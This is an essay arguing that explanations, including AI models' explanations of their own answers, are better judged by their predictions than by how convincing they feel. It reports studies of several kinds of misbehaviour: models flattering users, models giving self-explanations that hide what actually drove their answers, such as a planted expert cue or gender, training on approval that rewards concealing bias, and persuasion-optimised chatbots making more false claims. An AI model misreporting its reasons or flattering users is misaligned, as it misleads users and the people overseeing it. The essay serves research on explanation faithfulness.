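# Judging Explanations by Their Predictions Rather Than Their Persuasiveness

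## What it means to judge an explanation

An explanation says why something happened or why it is the way it is. Doctors explain symptoms, historians explain wars, and managers explain a bad quarter. AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also explain their own answers when asked. Some people judge an explanation by whether it feels right, some by how many facts it ties together, and some by whether it helps them predict what happens next.

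An explanation can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. The choice of standard matters most when a company trains an AI system to produce explanations that score well, because the system will then produce more of whatever the standard rewards.

### What an explanation consists of

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosophy of science. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim divided an explanation into the explanandum, the statement of what needs explaining, and the explanans, the set of statements offered to account for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* starts from this division. If the police report that a car crashed because the driver was speeding and the road was icy, the crash is the explanandum, and the speed and the ice make up the explanans.

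A statement can be true and well supported without explaining anything. A bird guide can describe a species perfectly without saying why it looks or behaves as it does. People also use "explain" for things that have little to do with causes, such as giving instructions for baking a pie or justifying a decision. A manager who turns down an applicant may justify the decision with entirely sound reasons, even if the real cause was a dislike of the applicant's accent. Similarly, when someone asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, it may list good reasons for that answer, which the person can mistake for an account of what produced it.

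### Four things "good" can mean

People who call an explanation good may mean that it is true, that it is convincing, that it helps them understand, or that it helps them predict.

Hempel and Oppenheim required every sentence in the explanans to be true. This rules out many explanations, but the manager's list could still pass, since each reason on it could be a fact about the applicant. Whether an explanation convinces depends partly on who reads it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a lay reader while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

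Understanding is harder to define. Hempel thought that an explanation gives understanding by showing that the event was to be expected, given the circumstances and the laws of nature. This view ties understanding closely to prediction. But a person can feel that they have grasped why something happened without being able to predict anything new. Predictive value is easier for an observer to check. The observer can give the explanation to one reader but not to another, ask both to forecast a case they have not seen, and compare their forecasts.

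Each of these claims needs its own evidence, as Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* about AI models that researchers use to account for human choices. Forecasting choices it has not seen before supports the claim that a model predicts, and experts finding its stated rationales sensible supports the claim that the rationales are plausible. Wang points out that one could satisfy both by combining an accurate predictor with a separate system that writes fluent rationales, and those rationales might still have nothing to do with why people chose as they did. So a predictive test of an explanation has to isolate what the explanation itself adds to a reader's forecasts, apart from the accuracy of the system that produced it.

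### How a language model comes to explain itself

A self-explanation is an AI model's statement, in ordinary language, of why it gave a particular output or how it behaves on a class of inputs. The term does not assume that the model introspected to write it.

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on all the text before it. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) compares two orders for the explanation and the answer. If the model writes its explanation first, the explanation can influence the answer. If it answers first, the user's question and the model's own answer both become input, and the model generates an explanation that fits them. That explanation may draw on whatever produced the answer, or it may be a reasonable story that anyone could write after seeing the question and the answer.

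*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how far a model's explanation can be from the cause of its answer. The experiment put a sentence before each multiple-choice question saying that a domain expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. In three small open models, this raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested credited the expert's opinion in 1.8% of cases or fewer, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The models may still have had internal access to the cause, since a computation could use a fact without naming it. Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models but could not settle this question. Either way, a reader who has only the explanation would usually not learn that the expert's opinion had affected the answer.

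Such gaps may arise partly because models learn to explain a task separately from learning to do it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how one of its models adds 36 and 59. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the exact last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic by itself. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recalls experiments that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

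Self-explanations still have some value. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers planted the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in all capitals, inside a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The ability to notice was real but unreliable. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and in 100 trials with nothing planted, the production models never reported a detection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides direct evidence that self-explanations are useful, since those of every model tested helped other models predict its behaviour. The evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer with the same behavioural data cannot use.

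### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction that most later work uses. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reports what actually drove the behaviour. It can have either property without the other. They worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For instance, a judge might read a model's estimate that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive account that has little to do with how the model reached that estimate.

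They also argued that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. Raters who already knew how the model reached its output would not need an explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. In the researchers' view, faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

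When nobody can see the true causes of an output, researchers need an indirect check. They usually use a counterfactual input, which is a changed version of an input, to see whether the output changes too. Ideally, the edit alters only one thing. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a 54-year-old man and the other a 26-year-old woman, each with a couple of good traits. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills, traits and age, but never gender. The researchers then swapped only the genders. Anyone who believed the explanations would have expected the model to choose the 26-year-old, now a man, again. Instead, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

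The same method can support an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes an error by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of random-number code could return. The proposed explanation was that the code's parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

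A single changed answer to a counterfactual input proves little. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can be enough to change a model's output, and that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. This is why Karvonen and colleagues sampled each version of the prompt 30 times and screened out edits that changed several things at once.

### Training signals and gaming

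A training signal, or reward, is the score that training pushes a model to increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The developer has the model write several responses to a prompt, rates them, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings can come from many sources, including checks for correct answers and users' opinions. Human opinions are slow to collect, so developers often train a second model on a sample of them and use it to score responses. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, call this second model a preference model.

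Any such score stands in for something the developer cares about but cannot measure directly. The score may match it well enough in the responses the developer has looked at, but training reinforces whatever raises the score, and that will include behavior that doesn't serve the original purpose. Raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure is called gaming. The model doesn't have to intend it, because if an empty trick earns a higher rating, training makes the trick more common. Siegel and colleagues describe a simple case. One early test of faithfulness inserts a word into the input and counts an explanation as unfaithful if the word changed the answer and the explanation leaves it out. A model that copies its entire input as its explanation never fails this test, even though readers learn nothing from the copy.

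Flattery is the best-documented way to game a score that depends on human approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably eager to please. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that had kept this tendency in check. Before the release, results on its standard tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it.

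People's ratings modestly favour flattery. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses in which a person had picked the better one. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of the pick, although no single feature changed the odds much and truthfulness also counted in a response's favour. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants also had more trust in the competence and integrity of a flattering model.

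### An invented example: the business plan

In an invented example, a user pastes a business plan into a chatbot, adds "I'm proud of this one", and asks whether the plan is sound. The model says it is, and the user asks why. Someone then runs the original request 20 times as written and 20 times without the remark about pride. The model calls the plan sound in 18 of the 20 answers with the remark and in 5 of the 20 without it. If the remark made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand such experiments.

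The model could have given any of three explanations.

| Self-explanation | What a reader would expect after the deletion |
|---|---|
| A: "The market is clear and the costs realistic." | About 18 of 20 again, since the market and the costs are the same |
| B: "I weigh strengths against weaknesses." | No particular change |
| C: "You said you were proud of it; otherwise I would have called it weak." | A steep fall |

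Only C would have led a reader to predict the direction of the change and most of its size. C was not exactly right, because taken literally it implies that the model would never call the plan sound, and the model still did so in a quarter of its answers.

A may well be true of the plan. The market could be clear and the costs realistic, and deleting the remark doesn't test either. But as an explanation of why the model said "sound", A is like the manager's list of reasons. B is hard to fault because it would fit any plan and any verdict. Real models often give explanations like this. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to forecast their own behaviour, and the forecasts were no more accurate than the same models' predictions for capable AI agents in general.

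Someone who had never seen this model, but knew that chatbots tend to flatter, could have written C, so C's success does not show that the model introspected. Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants of 2023 gave warmer feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) found that newer models still overpraise. They judged the praise excessive in 15.1% of responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates were much higher when users offered moral reasoning.

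### Three tests

People judge explanations by intuition, unification and prediction. An explanation passes the test of intuition if it feels right to the person who hears it, as A probably would to the proud author of the business plan. It passes the test of unification if it accounts for many different facts with few principles or patterns of argument. In the business-plan case, the same account would also have to cover the model's verdicts on other plans, and on poems and proofs. An explanation passes the test of prediction if someone who has read it can forecast what the model will do next, including on counterfactual inputs such as the plan without the remark. AI researchers measure this ability and call it counterfactual simulatability.

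## Fit with intuition: explanations that feel right

The test of intuition relies on what philosophers call the sense of understanding, the feeling of having grasped why something happened. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, quotes the philosopher Charles Peirce, who compared a good explanation to a key turning in a lock. People apply this test all the time, usually without deciding to. An AI company applies the test whenever it asks people which of two explanations they prefer.

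### The case for trusting the feeling

People react intuitively to an explanation within seconds, whereas checking the explanations in the business-plan example took 40 runs of the model.

Intuition also draws on knowledge that the person could never write out in full. A mechanic with years of experience with batteries and brakes, told that a flat battery made the brakes squeal, knows at once that something is wrong with the explanation. A formal test would require gathering that experience again.

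Intuition is often the only way to judge an explanation. Nobody can rerun a war or a bankruptcy with one cause removed. Someone reading a chatbot's explanation can't see inside the model and rarely has time to try changed versions of the question. Even a researcher with plenty of time has to choose which changes to try, and will start with the ones that seem likely to matter.

People have also had this feeling about some very good theories. Trout, who distrusts the feeling, acknowledges that Charles Darwin found the explanation of species by natural selection "so satisfactory". The physicist Jean Perrin described his wonder when very different measurements of molecules agreed, and concluded that molecules almost certainly exist.

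### Trout's argument against it

According to Trout, scientists and laypeople alike take the feeling that an explanation is right as a sign that it is correct, and they tend to stop looking once they have that feeling. Trout argues that this is a bad habit because the feeling doesn't reliably come with true explanations.

Feeling right is not enough to make an explanation good, because false explanations have felt right too. The ancient physician Galen blamed melancholy on black bile, and Trout supposes that the diagnosis was deeply gratifying. The astronomer Ptolemy was sure that the earth lay in the middle of the universe, because he thought the regular change in the length of the days would otherwise make no sense. Trout thinks people have more often felt they understood something when they didn't than when they did.

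An explanation can also be accurate without giving the reader a feeling of understanding. Trout describes experiments in which participants listened to words from a number of speakers over several days. They later recognised words faster and with fewer errors when the original speakers said them, although they had no idea that they had been learning the voices. The example is slightly odd, since the listeners explained nothing. Specialised science is a clearer case. No researcher can follow every part of modern physics or biology, so scientists rely on experts and textbooks for the rest, and those explanations can be accurate even if a particular reader finds them unsatisfying.

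Trout then argues that two well-known biases often produce this feeling. One is hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trip, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as more accurate than they had been, and after three to six months 84% of them showed the bias.

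Explanations are vulnerable to hindsight because they usually come after the event. Many stories could connect the same facts, but once someone has settled on one, the outcome seems inevitable. Trout suggests demonstrating this by telling a colleague that people are more likely to help a stranger when more bystanders are present. The colleague will probably explain why this is obvious, before learning that the experiment found the opposite.

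The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to pick the most frequent cause of death in the United States and to state the odds that they were right. Someone who gives odds of 100 to 1 should be wrong about 1% of the time, but people who gave those odds were wrong 27% of the time. Those who gave odds of 10,000 to 1 or higher were still wrong in 10 to 15% of cases. Training in a field doesn't remove the bias, since physicists and economists are overconfident within their own subjects.

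People rarely find out that the feeling has misled them. In Trout's example, interviewers often believe they have understood an applicant after an unstructured job or admissions interview. Simple statistical rules that ignore the interview predict applicants' later performance better than the interviewers do, and holding the interview makes people's predictions worse. But interviewers never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done.

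Trout concludes that the feeling of understanding is a valid sign of real understanding only when the explanation is accurate. If people can trust the feeling only when they already have a good theory, it may not help them tell whether a theory is good.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than this. These experiments tested forecasts and general knowledge, and none asked people to judge an explanation. Trout sees no reason why answers to "why" questions should be different, which is plausible but still an assumption. The overconfidence figures also show that people were much too confident, but were right more often when they were more confident. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, and those who gave far higher odds were right 85 to 90% of the time.

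### Understanding as a skill

Two years later, de Regt (2004) replied to Trout's argument in *Discussion note*. De Regt took Trout to be dismissing understanding as irrelevant or even dangerous to the search for truth, and defended a pragmatic view in which understanding helps scientists gain knowledge.

De Regt defends understanding as a skill. In de Regt (2015), someone understands a phenomenon if they can use a theory to predict how it will behave. The theory must be intelligible to the people who use it, but it doesn't have to be true, which allows for the simplified and even fictional models that scientists use every day. De Regt's earlier article *The Epistemic Value of Understanding* explains intelligibility through the features of a theory that make it easier for scientists to work with. One sign of intelligibility is that scientists can see roughly what follows from the theory without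 exact calculations. For instance, a student who understands how gases behave can say that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside before working out by how much.

Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2005) that de Regt had overlooked the difference between genuine and counterfeit understanding. Newman's *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* (2012) lists Trout's conditions for genuine understanding: the person's belief must be at least approximately true, they must have enough related theoretical knowledge, and a reliable process must have produced the belief.

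Newman criticises both accounts. A physics novice could memorise the law of refraction, the path of light through raindrops and the fact that a rainbow results. The novice might then meet all of Trout's conditions without seeing why light taking that path produces a rainbow, much as someone can memorise a grandmaster's game without knowing how to win at chess. De Regt's condition may be too strict, because a person can understand an explanation of how air pressure keeps a plane up without being able to work out anything new from the theory.

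Trout and de Regt disagree mostly about what understanding requires beyond the feeling of it. Trout says the belief has to be true or nearly so, while de Regt says the person has to be able to use the theory, which other people can check by setting them a problem.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments comparing how well people think they understand everyday devices, such as zips, locks and flush toilets, with how well they can explain them. Participants rated their understanding of a device, wrote a step-by-step explanation of how it works, and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, because trying to explain the device had shown people how much they didn't know. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, procedures and stories, so a general tendency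 to boast can't fully explain it.

One likely reason is that people seldom have to give a full explanation. They can see and handle the parts of a bicycle, and may mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. Someone asked to name a country's capital, by contrast, finds out immediately whether they know it.

Later work has supported the basic effect but not a popular claim about its consequences. A 2013 study reported that asking people to explain how government policies work made their political views more moderate. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated those experiments in 2021, participants again said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their views stayed as extreme as before. Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* extends the basic idea from laypeople to scientists.

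The illusion matters for anyone who judges explanations by readers' approval. A reader who says "now I understand" is giving the equivalent of the first of Rozenblit and Keil's two ratings. Asking the reader to use the explanation, for example to predict what would happen in a new case, would better show how much they had learned.

### Explanations with irrelevant brain science

Other experiments tested whether adding information that explains nothing can make an explanation feel better. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the original study, published by the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues in 2008. Participants read about psychological findings and rated explanations of them. Some explanations gave a real reason for the finding, while others merely restated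 it. Half of each kind also mentioned brain research that added nothing to the reasoning.

One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The extra sentence said that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe known to be involved in self-knowledge.

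The 2008 study included 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones. Adding the sentence about the brain raised novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings of them, and the experts found good explanations less satisfying with the sentence than without it.

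These results didn't show what people had responded to. For example, the explanations with brain research were longer, and perhaps people simply like longer explanations. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested this in the first of three experiments with students and online workers. (The abstract gives 322, 255 and 159 participants, but the methods sections give 381, 260 and 170.) The researchers varied length and brain research separately, and participants rated how satisfying each explanation was from −3 to +3.

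| What varied | Average rating | Average rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Good: 0.58 | Circular: −0.13 | 0.71 |
| Brain research | With: 0.34 | Without: 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Length | Long: 0.34 | Short: 0.12 | 0.22 |

Explanations were more satisfying when they were longer and when they included brain research, and neither effect accounted for the other. Each was about a third as large as the effect of the explanation's quality.

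In the second experiment, participants saw a good and a circular explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or said the two were equal. They chose the good one 72.0% of the time when both mentioned the brain and 63.5% when neither did. When only the circular explanation mentioned the brain, the share choosing the good one fell to 51.7%. Most of the drop came from the undergraduates. Many participants cited the mention of the brain as their reason, and one wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts".

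The third experiment compared plain references to "brain scans" with technical terms such as "fMRI" and "parietal lobe". The technical terms made no difference, so the appeal of these explanations did not come from jargon.

Väth and colleagues repeated the study in a preregistered online experiment, with their plan published beforehand. The 430 participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience, and they gave 1,624 ratings of explanations for 18 findings. Irrelevant brain research again raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise, and the researchers concluded that they had broadly confirmed the earlier work. But they didn't replicate the original finding that irrelevant brain research helped bad explanations more than good ones.

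They were more struck by how little the quality of an explanation affected its rating. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20 on the seven-point scale. Ratings varied about as much between psychological findings as between good and circular explanations. Even some experts gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3.

Väth and colleagues got a different result when they tested explanations of a single finding, the curse of knowledge. From 2008 to 2022, 887 students at the University of Göttingen rated the explanations in class on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without the brain sentence and 0.28 with it. The circular one stayed near zero either way. Results varied a lot from year to year, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part.

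Brain research seems to have a real but small effect. Väth and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect on laypeople. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that any information from a more basic science has this appeal, as when an explanation from biology includes irrelevant chemistry. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) did not find this broader effect in three preregistered experiments, some of which used the original materials. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, records another failure to replicate it.

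These experiments partly support both sides of the argument about intuition. On average, people preferred real explanations to empty ones, so their satisfaction was a sign of quality. But it was a weak sign, and an irrelevant sentence could change how satisfied people were.

### Approval as a training signal

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to explain its answers well, and trains it on people's approval. Raters compare pairs of responses, each with an explanation, and their choices train the preference model, or reward model, that scores the chatbot's responses.

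Developers often use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the picks into scores. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Training chooses the scores that make the raters' picks as probable as possible. For instance, if raters prefer one explanation to another in 70% of comparisons, its score should be about 0.85 higher than the other's. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each explanation a 50% chance of being preferred.

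The score depends only on the question and the text of the response. If two models give the same answer and the same explanation, word for word, they get the same score, even if the explanation is true of one model and false of the other. A more careful rater wouldn't help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish the two cases. In the business-plan example, the rater may well see that the user was proud of the plan, but can't tell whether this affected the answer.

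Training for approval could still make explanations more faithful by luck, if people happened to like the true explanation best. But people may prefer another explanation when the true one is unflattering, dull or strange. For example, "I agreed because you seemed to want me to" is unlikely to win many comparisons against a list of sensible reasons. Each time it loses, training makes the chatbot a little less likely to say it, even if the cause of the answer stays the same.

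Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) show in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that this kind of training can make explanations less faithful. They studied chain-of-thought explanations, in which a model writes out its reasoning along with its answer. The reward model has to judge both the quality of the answer and whether the explanation is appropriate (for example, whether it avoids bias or follows safety rules), and these goals can conflict.

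A model that recommends job applicants might gain points for picking the people the company would have hired and lose points when its explanation mentions gender. If past hiring favoured men, the model can get the best score by letting gender affect its picks while citing only experience and skills. An honest explanation would lower the score, and so would ignoring gender. The penalty was meant to discourage bias, but it trains the model only to leave gender out of its explanations.

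Ferreira and colleagues propose giving the reward model a causal attribution, which estimates what actually led to the model's answer. In the hiring example, the attribution might indicate that gender had a large effect. The reward model could then mark down an explanation that left gender out. In controlled settings, this made models less likely to produce misleading explanations.

The remedy adds the information that raters lack, so the reward no longer reflects only their approval. It also depends on the quality of the attribution. If the estimate misses a cause, the reward model has no basis for penalising an explanation that misses it too, and further training could favour causes that the attribution method tends to overlook.

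### Persuasive AI and accurate AI

In a related study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when developers select for persuasion. They had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues and rate their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. They compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

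To make models more persuasive, researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. With open models from Meta's Llama family, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The persuasion gain was smaller, averaging 0.63 points, for commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively.

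When a reward model picks the best of several responses, a rare false explanation can become common. Suppose a chatbot gives a pleasing but false explanation in one response out of ten, and the reward model always scores it highest. If the chatbot writes 12 responses, the chance that at least one contains the false explanation is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, so users would see it that often instead of 10% of the time, even though the chatbot itself hasn't changed.

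Other ways of making models more persuasive reduced accuracy more. The most effective instruction was to focus on facts and evidence. With it, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, versus fewer than 10 with other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

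Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate, compared with an average of under 6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

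The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it did not become significantly more persuasive. Across all the conditions, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and after controlling for that number, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims helped. The models were persuasive because they said a lot, and they made more mistakes when they did so. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points but left persuasion about the same.

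*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive on social and political issues than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Political arguments are different from self-explanations, but a chatbot may also be very persuasive when it explains its own reasoning. Participants in the study could at least look up the claims afterwards, while a user who reads a chatbot's account of its own reasoning usually can't check it.

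### How models can game approval

Making an explanation longer is one of the easiest ways to raise approval. In the 2015 experiments, longer explanations got higher ratings even when the extra words were padding, and the models in the persuasion research were more persuasive when they made more claims. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews earlier findings that people also like explanations with more causes. A chatbot could therefore win approval by listing six reasons for an answer when only one of them had an effect, and the reader would have no way to tell which one.

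The same review reports that people also prefer explanations that name the phenomenon, even if the name is empty. For example, a model might attribute its answer to its "contextual relevance assessment", which tells the reader only that it somehow decided what was relevant. It is less certain that technical language in general makes explanations more appealing, because jargon added nothing in the third of the 2015 experiments and the chemistry results failed to replicate.

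Fluency and coherence make an explanation feel right because they leave the reader with no obvious question to ask. Trout warns that unity and consistency are poor substitutes for truth, and that people readily make up a causal story when they don't have a tested one. The real causes of a model's output may be messy, so a faithful account might have to mention opposing influences or an accident of wording, which would make it sound worse.

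Flattering reasons appeal to people's opinion of themselves. Raters' mild preference for responses that agree with the user would also favour an explanation in which the model credits the user's clear thinking over one in which it admits giving in. An explanation can improve the model's image too, since "I weighed the evidence carefully" makes it sound more trustworthy than "I followed the first suggestion in your message".

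Most of these effects are small when one person reads one explanation. A difference of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale would hardly matter to a reader. But training repeats the comparison many thousands of times, and each time it shifts the model toward the kind of explanation that wins more often. A preference too weak for any rater to notice can therefore still have a consistent effect on the explanations the model produces.

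### Where approval is still useful

Approval measures qualities that depend on the reader well. If readers say an explanation is confusing, it is confusing for them, and no study of the model's inner workings could prove them wrong. Raters can also judge whether the tone is suitable, whether the explanation answers their question, and whether it assumes knowledge they don't have.

Raters can judge an explanation better when the evidence is in front of them. A programmer can run the code that a chatbot has explained, and a mathematician can check each step of a proof. These explanations are about the code or the proof itself, so raters can find mistakes in them. But the programmer and the mathematician would be no better than anyone else at judging why the chatbot wrote the code that way.

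The wording of the question to raters also matters. Raters who are asked which explanation is better may reward whatever feels true, but they know which explanation was easier to follow. A company could therefore ask which was easier to follow when choosing between explanations that give the same causes in different words. This would favor clearer wording without changing the content of the model's explanation of itself. The company would still need another way to check whether those causes are correct.

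## Explaining and predicting: how far they go together

One way to check the causes given in an explanation is to see whether its predictions come true. In the mid-twentieth century, some philosophers went further and held that explaining an event and predicting it are the same reasoning done at different times. Most had abandoned that view by the late 1960s, but parts of it survived the criticism.

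### The covering-law model

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) set out what philosophers now call the covering-law model, in which an explanation is an argument. Its premises are general laws and facts about the circumstances, and its conclusion describes the event. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and at least one of the laws must be needed for it to follow. The premises must also be testable and true.

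Their first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises. Heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and gives the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms and climbs, because it expands much more than glass. The laws of expansion, together with the facts about this thermometer, imply both the drop and the rise.

A cannonball shows how close this comes to prediction. On level ground and without air resistance, Newton's laws imply that the ball lands at a distance of

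*R* = *v*² sin(2*θ*) / *g*,

where *v* is its speed as it leaves the barrel, *θ* is the angle of the barrel and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. At 100 metres per second and 45 degrees, the distance is about 1,020 metres. A gunner who does this calculation before firing predicts where the ball will land. Someone who finds the ball afterwards and does the same calculation explains why it is there.

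Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had its premises in time could have used them to predict the event. Philosophers later called this the symmetry thesis, as Douglas recounts in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009). "Prediction" here covers any inference to something the person doesn't yet know, including something in the past. A geologist who says which fossils a rock will contain is making a prediction, even though the animals died long ago.

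Many everyday explanations fail this standard. People may say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. Hempel and Oppenheim considered such explanations incomplete and thought further research could sometimes fill in the missing laws and circumstances.

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel divided the thesis into two claims, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He defended the first but conceded that the second was open to question.

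### Predictions that don't explain

A barometer measures air pressure, and a sharp fall in its reading often comes before a storm. In the history *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Salmon supposes that a storm always follows such a fall. The reading and this law would then imply the storm, and the argument would fit the covering-law model. But the reading doesn't explain the storm, because a change in the atmosphere causes both.

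A defender of the model could reply that no such law exists, since barometers sometimes break. This reply doesn't help with the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger's example of a flagpole, which relies only on the fact that light travels in straight lines. If *h* is the height of the pole and *θ* is the angle of the sun above the horizon, the length of the shadow is

*s* = *h* / tan *θ*.

When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. Anyone who measures the shadow can also correctly infer that the pole is 10 metres high, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. The pole might be that high because someone ordered a 10-metre pole.

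Sailors were once in a similar position with the tides. Long before Newton, they could predict high and low water from the position and phase of the moon, but they didn't know how the moon affected the sea. Salmon says they could predict the tides without being able to explain them.

The most natural repair is to require the premises to cite causes of the event, which rules out both the barometer and the shadow. But Hempel would not add the word "cause" without analysing it, and supporters of the model generally analysed causes as regularities. That doesn't solve the problem, because the barometer and the storm are regularly connected too. The philosopher Philip Kitcher instead tried to exclude the shadow by asking which patterns of argument unify the most facts. Both repairs imply that a successful prediction can fail to explain.

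### Explanations that don't predict

Hempel's other claim, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, has also met objections. The best known comes from the philosopher Michael Scriven and concerns paresis, a late form of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so doctors can explain a patient's paresis by the earlier infection. But according to Salmon, only about 25% of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the better prediction for any one of them is that they won't.

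Hempel bases his reply on the idea that an explanation shows the event was to be expected, either with certainty or at least with reasonable probability. By this standard, syphilis is only part of the explanation, and a full one would also have to include why this patient developed paresis when most people with syphilis don't. The reply is fair if the question is why one patient with syphilis developed paresis and another didn't, but it is less convincing if the question is why the patient has paresis and a neighbour without syphilis doesn't.

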